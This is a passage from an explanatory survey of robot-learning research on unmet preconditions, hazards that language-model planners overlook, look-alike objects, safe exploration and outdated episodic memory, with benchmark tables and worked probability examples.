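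In the first condition, the researchers changed the actual scene but not the instruction. For example, they closed a container that the robot had to put something into, so the robot had to open it first. In the second condition, they kept the actual scene the same but made its state hard to tell from the image, for example by showing a bowl as both upright and upside down. The robot's usual movements would still work in this condition.

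The researchers tested three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. All six had trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of successful runs:

| Model | Type | Original scene | Changed precondition | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 97.0 | 39.4 | 88.2 |
| π0 | VLA | 92.5 | 37.1 | 70.7 |
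| π0.5 | VLA | 97.2 | 45.5 | 85.8 |
| FastWAM | World-action model | 98.8 | 43.6 | 94.7 |
| LingBot-VA | World-action model | 97.0 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| LaWAM | World-action model | 98.5 | 41.4 | 91.3 |

The averages mix containers and object positions in different proportions, so it is fairer to compare them separately. The gap remains in both comparisons. With containers, π0.5 succeeded 65% of the time when their state had really changed and 97% when it was merely ambiguous. With object positions, it succeeded 30% and 84% of the time. Predicting the future scene did not help much, since the world-action models did about as badly as the VLAs when a precondition changed.

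*LIBERO-VPro* concludes that the main difficulty is adapting the sequence of actions, more than interpreting the image. The results are consistent with a policy that replays a familiar routine. Such a policy would do well with an ambiguous image because it largely ignores the container's state, and would do badly when that state mattered. The paper therefore does not treat a high score on ambiguous images as proof of good vision.

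Other parts of the benchmark support this reading. The models still succeeded in 81 to 93% of runs when the researchers partly or completely hid the target object from view. When they moved the target and put a different object in its usual place, success fell to 22% or less, and the gripper often moved toward the wrong object. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials of a pick-and-place task under normal conditions but in only one of ten with the objects rearranged this way.

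Replay may not explain every failure with a changed precondition. A model could detect that the container is closed and still fail because no demonstration for that instruction began by opening it. The success rates do not show which of these happened. The difference matters less for safety, since in both cases the model has learned neither to open the container nor to stop.

The experiment also did not measure how dangerous the robot's actions were. The score does not distinguish an arm that hovered in front of a closed drawer from one that pressed a bowl against the drawer. The real-robot trials did not include changed preconditions, so the size of the effect outside simulation is unknown.

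### Hazards that a planner can read about

Conditions for safety need a different test, in which the action would work but should not happen. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, built one for language models that plan household tasks. They published it in October. Each hazard in it consists of an action, the categories of object involved, and the property values that make the action dangerous. For wiping a hot burner, the definition looks roughly like this:

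| Part of the definition | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Wipe |
| Object categories | Stove burner; cloth or towel |
| Properties that decide | Temperature; whether the burner is on |

The benchmark has 41 hazards of this kind, such as pouring wine on a houseplant and switching on a microwave with metal inside. To create an unsafe test case, the researchers copied a simulated home and edited the relevant properties until the action became dangerous. For the safe version, they kept the original values or changed them to remove the danger. They also made sure the ordinary preconditions held, so the cloth was always available and the burner could be wiped. From more than 730,000 combinations, they selected 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases that differed from each other as much as possible.

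Nine language models labeled each action as safe or unsafe. Instead of camera images, they were given a written description of the home that included facts such as the burner's temperature. In a second test, the models planned 243 complete tasks, such as making breakfast, in homes with an average of 12 hazards. Every task had at least one safe plan. A text-based simulator ran the models' plans and checked both for ordinary preconditions and for hazards during and after the task, using a separate part for each check.

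The results for five of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions accepted | Safe and successful plans, basic prompt | Safe and successful plans, with safety help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 77.3 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 84.0 | 25.1 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 78.6 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 93.4 | 15.6 | 30.6 |
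| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 16.5 | 44.9 |

The safety help in the last column consisted of written guidelines, example plans that avoided hazards, and a request to review the finished plan for dangers. With the basic prompt, Gemini completed 93% of the tasks, but most of its successful plans triggered at least one hazard.

Farag and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to difficulty applying safety knowledge over long plans. Length must contribute, since a model with a 97% chance of avoiding each of 12 independent hazards would avoid all of them only 69% of the time. But the prompts also differed. The first asked directly whether an action was safe and named several types of hazard, while the basic planning prompt did not mention safety. With the extra help, the share of Gemini's plans without any hazard rose from 37% to 85%, so it evidently had much of the relevant knowledge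 but wasn't using it.

Part of that gain may come from hints about the test, because the guidelines summarised the hazards in the dataset. An engineer writing guidelines for a real kitchen has no such summary and still faces the qualification problem. The guidelines also reduced the share of tasks that some models completed, safely or not. For GPT-5 mini, it fell from 83% to 61%.

The benchmark defines a safe plan strictly, so leaving the fridge open counts as a hazard just as a fire does, although the researchers also rated hazards by severity. The models did not reliably prioritise the worst hazards. They were generally good at recognising the most severe group and somewhat worse at the next, which includes putting an electronic device in water. When planning with all the safety help, they left an average of 57% of the hazards they encountered unresolved.

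All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. But the test is easier than the task a robot would face in a kitchen, because the description states that the burner is hot and the robot would have to find that out.

### Repairing knowledge after a failure

Since nobody can list every precondition in advance, some researchers have tried to let robots discover the missing ones. An early example is RAPid-Learn (Goel et al., 2022), whose agent plans how to make a pogo stick in a simple grid world inspired by the game Minecraft. The pogo stick requires a crafting table, and in one experiment the researchers set the table on fire. The agent's rules did not mention fire, so it produced its usual plan and got stuck when the crafting step failed.

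At that point the agent switched to reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and learning from rewards. It received 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the old plan could continue, lost 350 for a mistake that made the goal unreachable, and lost 1 for each step that did neither. It tried new objects and actions more often because it assumed that whatever was new had caused the failure. Eventually it learned to fetch water and spray the table.

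In the harder version, where the water was elsewhere in the world, this took about 4,400 to 8,600 steps, depending on how the agent explored. Two methods that adapted an existing policy without a planner needed about 167,000 and 790,000 steps. The agent then succeeded in at least 98% of attempts.

Fire in this world only blocks access to the table and cannot hurt the agent, so thousands of attempts use only computing time. The agent also never added "the table is not burning" to its preconditions. Instead, it kept the new routine as a backup for when the original action failed. A physical robot built the same way would reach for the burning table each time before fetching the water.

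In *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots*, Jazzaa, McCluskey and Peebles (2025) corrected the preconditions themselves on a physical robot. A small humanoid called NAO had to walk to a table and grip a cup. It could reach the cup from 15 to 23 cm away, but the researchers deliberately gave its planner an upper limit of 27 cm, so the planner sometimes positioned the robot too far away.

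Their method records the values, such as distance and angle, from every successful grip. After a failure, it looks for values that never occurred in a success. If the robot failed at 27 cm and its nearest success was at 23 cm, the method moves the limit one step towards the successful value, for example to 26 cm. The change stays temporary until the action works. After repeated failures, the planner had the correct limit of 23 cm.

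The method identified faulty distances with 94% accuracy, but faulty angles with only 44%. It also had trouble when a distance and an angle were each acceptable alone but failed in combination. From 15 cm away, the robot could grip a cup up to 25 degrees to one side, but from 20 cm only up to about 12 degrees. The accuracy for such combinations was 64%, even though the researchers had told the system that distance and angle were related. Poor distance measurements from NAO's camera caused further errors, because 23 cm appeared among both the successes and the failures.

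Jazzaa and colleagues illustrate how the method might find a condition that is missing altogether with the example of a robot that fails to unscrew a greasy bolt. Grease was absent from all earlier successes, so the system could infer that the bolt has to be clean. They did not test this example, and it would work only if the robot already measured grease. The system can choose among the properties in its records but cannot yet add one that no engineer thought of.

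Both methods also depend on the robot detecting a failure. If it wipes a hot burner and the burner ends up clean, the first method never starts learning, and the second adds "hot" to the values that have worked. Engineers could count a scorched cloth as a failure if the robot can detect it, but the robot would still have to scorch one cloth to learn the rule.

### Comparing the scene with earlier successes

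A robot can avoid this problem by checking preconditions before it acts. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that does not require a handwritten list of preconditions. Before each step of a plan, the robot turns its camera image and depth measurements into a scene graph, which is a network of objects, their states (such as "open" or "empty") and the relations between them (such as "inside" or "on top of"). The robot then compares this graph with graphs of earlier scenes that counted as suitable for the same step.

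The similarity score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{node}} + S_{\text{edge}} + S_{\text{struc}}}{3}$$

$S_{\text{node}}$ measures how well the objects and their states match, $S_{\text{edge}}$ measures how many relations match, and $S_{\text{struc}}$ compares how many connections each object has. If the best match reaches a threshold (0.85 in the main experiments), the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, a language model, GPT-4o, decides whether the difference matters and revises the plan if it does.

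In one example, the robot is about to put a mug into a coffee machine that already has a cup in it. The extra cup lowers the score, and GPT-4o generates the explanation that the machine may have no room for the mug. The robot puts the mug down, takes the cup out, and picks the mug up again.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated kitchen tasks in which the original plan always failed. The robot completed 79% of the tasks with their early check, 67% with a method that looked for failures after each step, and 50% when GPT-4o judged camera images before each step. The early check was also faster than checking after each step, taking 143 seconds per task compared with 169. Because every task contained a problem, the success rates do not measure how often the check would interrupt a robot when nothing was wrong.

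On 30 recorded failures of a real robot arm, GPT-4o detected 77% of the problems from scene graphs and 57% from images. When it also received a list of the objects present, it detected 83% and 80% respectively, a difference of one case. Much of the scene graph's benefit may therefore come from identifying which objects are present.

The score is more sensitive to an extra object, which changes all three of its parts, than to a change of state, which changes only $S_{\text{node}}$. Suppose a scene has five objects and one of them is in a completely different state, with a match of 0 instead of 1. $S_{\text{node}}$ falls to 0.8 and the other two parts stay at 1, so the total is 0.93 and the robot proceeds without asking GPT-4o. The researchers illustrate their method with a dirty pan that triggers the check, but by this formula a difference in cleanliness alone would have little effect. Many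 safety preconditions are single states like this, and a camera may not detect the relevant one.

The store of earlier scenes can also perpetuate mistakes. When GPT-4o approves an unfamiliar scene, the robot saves it as a reference before carrying out the action, which reduces calls to GPT-4o over time. But if GPT-4o mistakenly approves a pan on a hot burner, similar scenes will then pass the comparison without being sent to GPT-4o.

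## Objects that look alike but behave differently

Comparing a scene with earlier ones works only if the camera records the differences that affect how objects behave. A shelf may hold two opaque detergent bottles, one full and one nearly empty, or a glass tumbler beside a clear plastic one. Look-alike objects such as these respond differently to the same action, but the robot's sensors cannot tell them apart.

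### Why more images do not help

Look-alike objects are a case of state aliasing, in which different physical situations produce the same internal state in the robot. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called the problem perceptual aliasing and regarded it as an unavoidable consequence of active perception. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLA*, write the condition as

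$$o^{(1)} \approx o^{(2)}, \qquad a^{(1)} \neq a^{(2)}$$

Two situations can produce nearly the same observation $o$ but need different actions $a$. A policy that receives only the image $o$ responds to identical images with the same action or, if it chooses partly at random, with the same probability for each action.

Suppose people demonstrate how to move bottles, 5% of which are heavy. The demonstrators can feel the weight and handle the heavy ones differently, but the robot's policy sees only the image. If it copies the demonstrations faithfully, it learns a mixture:

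$$\pi(a \mid o) = 0.05\,\pi_{\text{heavy}}(a) + 0.95\,\pi_{\text{light}}(a)$$

A policy that samples from a mixture treats one bottle in twenty as heavy, but it picks that bottle at random. More recordings make the 5% estimate more precise without showing which bottles are heavy. Policies that output a single prediction also fail. If light bottles need a grip of 4 N and heavy ones 7 N, a network that minimises squared error outputs the average, 4.15 N, and one that minimises absolute error outputs the median, 4 N, so both drop the heavy bottles.

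State aliasing therefore limits how often a policy can succeed. If half of the look-alike objects need one action and half need another, a policy that sees only the image can choose correctly at most about half the time. In *ForceHarness*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated task in which a robot had to judge whether a cube weighed 150 or 600 g. A hand-written program succeeded in all 50 trials with force readings and in 25 when it made the same movements without them. They also cite results from another simulated benchmark, ForceBench, in which π0.5 learned a weighing task from 200 demonstrations. The model succeeded in 54% of trials with images alone and in 99.5% with one method of adding force readings.

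Whether two objects look alike depends on the sensors. A better camera might show the liquid level through a thin bottle wall, and knowing which shelf a bottle came from might also help. In those cases the observations differ, and more data can help. In other tasks, there is no such cue. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) describes a real door that opens with a push or a pull depending on a lock hidden behind it, and a block whose friction varies between trials.

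When an object's property has changed, as with the mug full of coffee, correcting the robot's record of that object fixes the error. But two bottles that look alike can differ in weight without either having changed. If the robot drops a heavy bottle and corrects its record for "this kind of bottle", it will then expect the light ones to be heavy. It needs a separate record for each bottle and a way to tell which one is in front of it. Searching past episodes by visual similarity doesn't tell the bottles apart, because episodes with either bottle match the scene equally well.

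Sometimes recent events show which situation the robot is in. In one of Lian and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot holding a slice of bread has to put it in a skillet or back on a plate, depending on the stage of the task. The image is almost the same in both cases. Across 12 such tasks, a VLA that saw only the current image succeeded 9.0% of the time, and one that also used a summary of recent images succeeded 45.8% of the time. Adding the last four images barely helped (10.4%), but adding four images spread over the last 16 raised success to 28.1%, probably because they included the event that mattered. *UniMem* (2026) addresses the same problem by storing a written record of events along with selected images.

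Past images help a robot tell similar objects apart only if they show the difference. A video of two identical-looking bottles that nobody touches doesn't show which is heavier. A robot that has lifted both can remember the answer as long as it keeps track of which bottle is which. If someone rearranges the shelf while the robot is in another room, it has to lift them again.

### When a test lift is worth it

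Suppose again that 5% of the bottles with a given look are heavy. A bold move, such as a fast lift with one hand, has a loss of 0 if the bottle is light and 100 if it is heavy, because a heavy bottle falls. A cautious move, slow and with support from below, always has a loss of 1 because it takes longer. The bold move has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the cautious one is better. The bold move is better only when the chance of a heavy bottle is below 1%.

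The robot could also lift the bottle slightly first. Suppose this test gives the right answer, "light" or "heavy", 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the bottle is heavy after each reading:

$$P(\text{heavy} \mid \text{reads light}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.005}{0.86} \approx 0.6\%$$

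$$P(\text{heavy} \mid \text{reads heavy}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 32\%$$

| | Chance of heavy | Cost of bold move | Cost of cautious move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 5 | 1 | Cautious |
| Test reads "light" | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1 | Bold |
| Test reads "heavy" | 32% | 32 | 1 | Cautious |

Light bottles are so common that a "heavy" reading is wrong about two times in three, but the robot should still respond to one with caution. If the robot tests every bottle and then makes the better choice, its average loss is 0.64, compared with 1 if it is always cautious. The test is therefore worth doing only if its time and risk add a loss of less than 0.36.

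This saving comes with more accidents. In this example, a robot that is always cautious never drops a bottle. One that trusts the test uses the bold move on 5 heavy bottles in every 1,000 it handles, and drops them. Trusting the test still comes out ahead because the calculation treats each drop as only 100 times as bad as a slow lift. If a drop is more than about 172 times as bad, perhaps because the bottle contains acid, the robot should be cautious whatever the test shows.

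The 5% figure is also prior knowledge and can go out of date. If the share of heavy bottles rises to 20%, a "light" reading leaves a 2.7% chance that the bottle is heavy, so the robot should be cautious after either reading. A robot that still assumes 5% would make the bold move and drop 20 bottles in 1,000 instead of 5.

Partially observable Markov decision processes are the general model for such choices. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, drew on operations research to solve them. The robot keeps a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it after every observation. It compares tests with other actions by their expected results, including the value of what it might learn.

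In a well-known example from an MIT lecture (2025), a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. After one roar from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. If the second roar also comes from the left, the right-hand door is safe with a probability of 97%, and opening it has an expected value of about 6.7.

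Repeating a test helps this much only if the errors are independent. A robot with a miscalibrated force sensor could get the same wrong reading every time it lifts the bottle.

### Testing without causing damage

A robot that lifts a bottle to find out its weight risks dropping it. With the numbers above, test lifts cause more harm than they prevent if the robot drops more than about 7% of the heavy bottles during them.

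Sun and colleagues gave general-purpose AI models a set of ready-made force skills, including one that lifts an object and holds it still while the robot averages the force. A real robot arm had to put the heaviest of three look-alike bottles on one plate and the lightest on another. With these skills, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right steps in all ten trials. Without them, it failed in all ten, which is consistent with guessing, since random placement would succeed one time in six. The arm had no wrist force sensor and estimated the force from its joints. Its estimates in grams were unreliable but good enough to rank the bottles. Touch during the grasp can also distinguish look-alikes, as Liu and colleagues found with their pairs of objects.

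A model may correctly plan a test and still be unable to carry it out. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) included two simulated tasks in which the robot had to act to uncover a hidden fact. The older GPT-5.5 produced correct plans 94% of the time, but it never succeeded on this type of task when it had to control the robot.

The bottle-sorting and planning scores count only wrong choices. Sun and colleagues measured damage in a separate simulated test, in which a handle was either locked or stiff. A stiff handle came free at 6 to 11 N, so the robot had to pull to find out which it was, and pulling too hard damaged the handle. GPT-6 Astra overloaded half of these handles without force skills, but with them it caused no damage in 140 runs across seven tasks. Policies trained on about 200 demonstrations per task caused damage in 13 to 29 of their 140 runs, and adding force readings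 to their input did not consistently improve their success. Sun and colleagues explain that force readings alone neither teach a policy to probe an object nor limit how hard it pulls.

### How Safe Stochastic Explorer widens its safe area

Limiting a robot's force is not enough if a gentle push can knock something over. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for a robot that has to push past containers it has no information about. The containers look identical but can differ in friction, mass and centre of mass. The robot has to reach the other side of a table without tipping any container by more than 18 degrees, and it cannot get there without touching at least one.

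The method gives each position of the robot's hand a danger score $q$, the container's tipping angle plus a closeness term of at most 5. The limit on $q$ is 23, so a container that the hand is touching may tip by up to 18 degrees. The closeness term makes the score rise before contact, which gives the robot a smoother pattern to learn.

The robot does not know the score at positions it has not tried. It estimates them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby measurements and becomes less certain further away from them. For each position $x$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The robot uses them to calculate a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate:

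$$u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x), \qquad l(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how cautious the robot is. The robot treats a position as safe if the pessimistic estimate $u(x)$ is within the limit. If only the optimistic estimate $l(x)$ is within the limit, the position might be safe, but the robot does not go there yet.

The robot starts in a small area known to be safe and moves in steps of only 1 cm. It looks for positions that might be safe and would bring it closer to the goal, then moves to a nearby safe position where it can learn more about them. There it measures how far the containers tip and updates its model. If a container has barely moved, the safe area grows, and the robot can push a little further. If the container has started to lean, the positions beyond remain off limits, and the robot looks for another way through.

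Pushing an unfamiliar container can also move things in unexpected ways, so before each step the robot checks the whole range of positions where its hand might end up, not just the intended one. If it runs out of useful positions to try, it lowers $\beta$ by 1% at a time, to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, it accepts a position with up to about a 7% chance of exceeding the limit, assuming the model's uncertainty estimate is accurate.

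This method avoids state aliasing by building a separate model for each container, so what the robot learns from a light container never raises its confidence about the heavy one beside it. Each model also records the hand's position relative to its container, so earlier measurements remain useful after the container moves. However, the robot has to learn about each container from scratch.

Shinde and colleagues ran 55 simulated trials in 11 layouts, with containers 20 cm tall that weighed between 0.25 and 5 kg. They compared their method with a version that made no allowance for unexpected movement. They also tried two sizes of allowance, equivalent to standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.4 cm per step. The numbers of trials were:

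| Method | Reached the goal safely | Exceeded the safety limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for unexpected movement | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| Smaller allowance | 45 | 2 | 8 |
| Larger allowance | 42 | 0 | 13 |

The improvement over the version without an allowance is large. As expected, the more cautious allowance led to fewer violations and more unfinished runs than the other, but the difference is only a few trials. Zero violations in 55 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

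The researchers also tested the method without objects, on a simulated ground robot that had to avoid hazards such as craters. In a version with a grid of positions, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time but reached the goal safely in all 80 trials. With the comparison method, it entered a hazard in 65% of the trials. The grid version also required a safe route back from every position the robot entered. The version for containers drops that requirement, so the robot can get stuck.

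In the hardware tests, a real arm with a spatula pushed between Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam. It reached the goal in both an easy and a hard layout without tipping any can too far. An arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over in both. So the method can work outside simulation, but two layouts are too few to estimate how often it would fail, and a comparison method that ignores the cans is easy to beat.

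Tipping is a physical danger, so these results bear more directly on safety than a task success rate does. The method still depends on favourable conditions. A camera tracked printed markers on the cans to measure their angles, and the method does not account for one container knocking over another. It also relies on danger rising gradually. A can leans before it falls, which gives the robot a warning, but a cracked glass may break without one.

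### Visual habits that override the instruction

With look-alike bottles, the policy never receives the information it needs. A VLA can make the same kind of mistake even when the information is in its instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., February 2026) studied this with a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. The benchmark keeps the familiar LIBERO scenes but gives the robot different feasible instructions, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training. It has 50 tasks, and each model attempted each of them 50 times.

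The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the task. They did the same for the task that the model had learned in that scene. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the object from training | Completed the instructed task | Completed the task from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
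| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

All four models completed the old task far more often than the instructed one. Fang and colleagues call this repetition of a familiar routine a vision shortcut.

To check this explanation, they ran the original LIBERO tasks without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% with instructions, and π0.5 succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 96.9%. π0 relied more on the instructions, and its success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5% without them. In one set of ten tasks that all share the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored about 10% without instructions. A policy would get the same score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time, so both models had reached the limit that state aliasing imposes.

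The familiar object also seems to attract the robot. When the researchers removed it from one group of scenes, three of the models touched the named object in 64% of runs on average, up from 39%, and completed the task in 40%, up from 20%.

A real robot arm made similar mistakes with three identical white cups. The researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the others. The robot then reached for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one, and in seven when asked for the right one. In another test, they asked it to put only an apple on a tray, and it often added a banana because the sequence it had practised included both.

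Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by running a second model that ignores the instruction and comparing the two outputs:

$$a = a_{\text{vision}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{vision}})$$

The difference in brackets is the part of the movement that comes from the words, and a value of $\omega$ above 1 amplifies it. With $\omega = 1.5$, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 21.7% of simulated runs, up from 13.2%, and it completed the old task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. With the real cups, when asked for the left one, the robot still reached for the middle one in seven of ten trials.

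Adding a second demonstration for the left cup also helped, raising the number of trials in which π0.5 picked it up from one in ten to four. When the researchers used their correction as well, the number rose to eight. More data can work here because the instruction distinguishes the cups.

In these experiments, Fang and colleagues measured only wrong choices, not excessive force, spills or breakages. Picking up the wrong white cup harms nobody, but the same habit would be dangerous if a user asked for the left of two identical spray bottles because the other contained bleach.

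### World models and places that look alike

A world model can fail to distinguish look-alike objects when it predicts the results of actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this "counterfactual collapse" in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*. The model predicts plausible images for two actions, but its internal representations of the results are almost the same, even though one action leads to success and the other to failure. A planner that relies on the model then has no good basis for choosing between the actions.

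Their September study proposed a training method that compares the predicted results of different actions. It pushes apart the internal representations of results that look similar but have different consequences, and pulls together those of results that look different but have the same consequence.

One of their tests was a simulated maze with repeated corridor textures, where different places looked nearly identical and required different turns. The researchers then made the views even less informative and measured how often each model's plans led to success. Each result is the average of five training runs, each tested on 100 episodes:

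| Model | Standard maze | Maximum aliasing | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang's method | 78.9% | 66% | 84% |
| Model trained to predict the value of plans | 67.3% | 55% | 82% |
| Model trained mainly to reconstruct images | 52.4% | 38% | 73% |

The new method had the highest success rate at every level of aliasing, but it lost about as many percentage points as the others when aliasing increased, so its lead over the value-based model stayed at about 11 points. Training on pairs that looked alike but had different consequences did seem to help. When the researchers left these pairs out, success in the standard maze, which already contains repeated textures, fell from 78.9% to 69.1%, close to the value-based model's 67.3%.

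Part of the new method's advantage may come from training on labels from the simulator that gave the true consequences of actions. The other models did not receive these labels, and Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not yet run a comparison in which every model does. A real robot would need another source for this information, such as touch sensors or people labelling the results.

The maze also differs from a shelf of bottles because the robot can work out where it is by remembering its route. Nothing in the maze can break or fall, so the test measures only wrong choices. Another simulated test, a long kitchen task, comes closer to a safety problem because an early action could make a later step impossible without any immediate visible sign. The researchers counted failures that occurred because the planner chose a plan that the model rated highly but that turned out badly. Their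 share was 9.7% with the new method, compared with 18.4% with the value-based model, although the researchers did not measure whether the bad plans would have damaged anything.

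## Past experience reused after the world has changed

Episodic memory lets a robot repeat what it did on a similar occasion instead of working out every action from scratch. This is fast and often works, but it can lead the robot into a memory trap, where the stored action no longer suits the situation.

### From a stored episode to a repeated action

Bhattacharjya, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *MemoGuard*, describe the process for a robot that inspects corridors, for example after a disaster, and must decide for itself when it loses contact with its operators. Each of its records has five parts:

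| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the robot was trying to do, such as inspecting a target by the side route if that is safe |
| Situation | Location, target, visibility, obstacles, route cost, battery range, confidence in its own position |
| Action | What the robot did |
| Conditions | What the action relied on, such as an open corridor and enough battery |
| Outcomes | How often the same action in the same situation succeeded and failed |

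When the robot next has to decide, it sets aside the records with a different purpose, location, target or stage of the mission. It then scores the others by their similarity to the present situation:

$$S = 0.8\,S_{\text{env}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{agent}}$$

$S_{\text{env}}$ compares visibility, obstacles and route cost, and $S_{\text{agent}}$ compares battery range and confidence in position. Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the simplest form of reuse, the robot takes the record with the highest score and repeats the action recorded there.

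Like the average used to compare scene graphs, this score can stay high when a single precondition is unmet. Suppose the two halves of $S_{\text{agent}}$ count equally and the present situation matches a record in everything except the battery, which was full then and is nearly empty now. The record still scores 0.9 out of 1, even though the robot may run out of power halfway.

Other robots compare camera images. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The robot then retrieves the record whose embedding is closest to that of the current view. As with the look-alike bottles, a full mug seen from the side matches records of the empty one, and requiring a higher similarity score would not exclude those records.

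### How quickly records go out of date

The age of a record gives a rough idea of whether it is still true. Suppose the fact in it changes at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the chance of a change in any short time $dt$ is $\lambda\,dt$. The probability $p$ that no change has happened yet then shrinks in proportion to itself:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

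If a fact changes at a rate of 0.1 times a day, it lasts 10 days on average, and a record of it has about a 50% chance of still being true after a week ($e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50$). A robot that requires 95% confidence can rely on the record for only about 12 hours.

The rate varies greatly between objects. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, list typical times for which household objects stay in one place. The table applies the formula to values from their ranges:

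| Object | Average stay | Still there after a day | Still there after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 day | 37% | 0.1% |
| Mug | 2 days | 61% | 3% |
| Chair | 10 days | 90% | 50% |
| Fridge | 10 years | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A hand-written table of how long each type of object stays in place can predict badly, even if its values look sensible. Canh and colleagues tested one in simulated homes, using an error score that penalizes confident mistakes. The table scored 0.545, while a single rate for all objects, tuned on data, scored 0.341 (lower is better). The simulator did not move objects according to their type, which put the table at a disadvantage, but objects in a real household may not match the table either.

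Their own method scored 0.265. It takes a starting rate from training objects that look similar, then adjusts it for each object. A constant rate gives the same prediction for a mug that has stood untouched for months as for one that someone put down yesterday. The method learns this adjustment from regular habits. In a small set of real rooms where objects moved between nearly every pair of visits, the single tuned rate did better, scoring 0.427 to the method's 0.498.

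The surroundings matter too. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, give the example of two cars, one waiting at a traffic light and one in a parking space. A VLM can tell from the scene that the first will leave much sooner. They also let the rate change over time:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the timescale. Setting $k = 1$ gives the constant-rate model. A change becomes more likely as time passes if $k$ is above 1, and less likely if $k$ is below 1. None of these curves rises, but a mug that leaves the cupboard in the morning is often back by evening, so *Perpetua* (2025) models reappearance as well as disappearance.

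A robot can delete a doubtful record, or keep it and act more cautiously. If it deletes records whose probability of still being true falls below a threshold, a strict threshold leaves few outdated records but discards many true ones. When Canh and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 to 1, the rate of outdated entries fell from 13.7% to zero, but the rate of premature removals rose from 4.5% to 95.5%. For robots that keep doubtful records, *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) describes maps that store an estimate of whether each object's entry is still valid, which lets a robot be cautious around objects that may have changed.

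All of these methods track where objects are, which a camera can update while the robot does other work, but a camera cannot update a record of the mug's weight. A robot that sees the mug every hour has good reason to believe that it is still on the table, but its evidence that the mug is empty dates from the last time it lifted the mug. The robot needs to store a separate time for each fact, because a single "last seen" time for the whole object would make the weight look much more certain than it is.

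### Checking a record before reusing it

MemoGuard, the system that Bhattacharjya and colleagues presented in July 2026, tests the conditions of a record after retrieving it. The robot repeats the action only if the record passes three checks:

- **Route.** The corridor that the action needs is open, and any viewpoint it relies on still exists.
- **Battery.** The present charge minus the estimated cost of the action stays above a safety floor. With a charge of 40, a cost of 20 and a floor of 25, the robot rejects the record.
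- **Past outcomes.** The share of successes among earlier attempts is high enough.

If a check fails, a small language model on board chooses the action instead.

They tested this in a simulator with about 11,500 stored episodes. To create memory traps, they took ordinary missions and changed one thing: they blocked a route, removed an alternative viewpoint or cut the starting battery by 15%. Every mission remained possible. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot ended below the battery floor:

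| Trap | Reuse of the most similar record | Language model decides every step | MemoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | 44.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Removed viewpoint | 71.2 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| Reduced battery | 86.8 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| Average | 67.4 | 16.5 | 15.8 |

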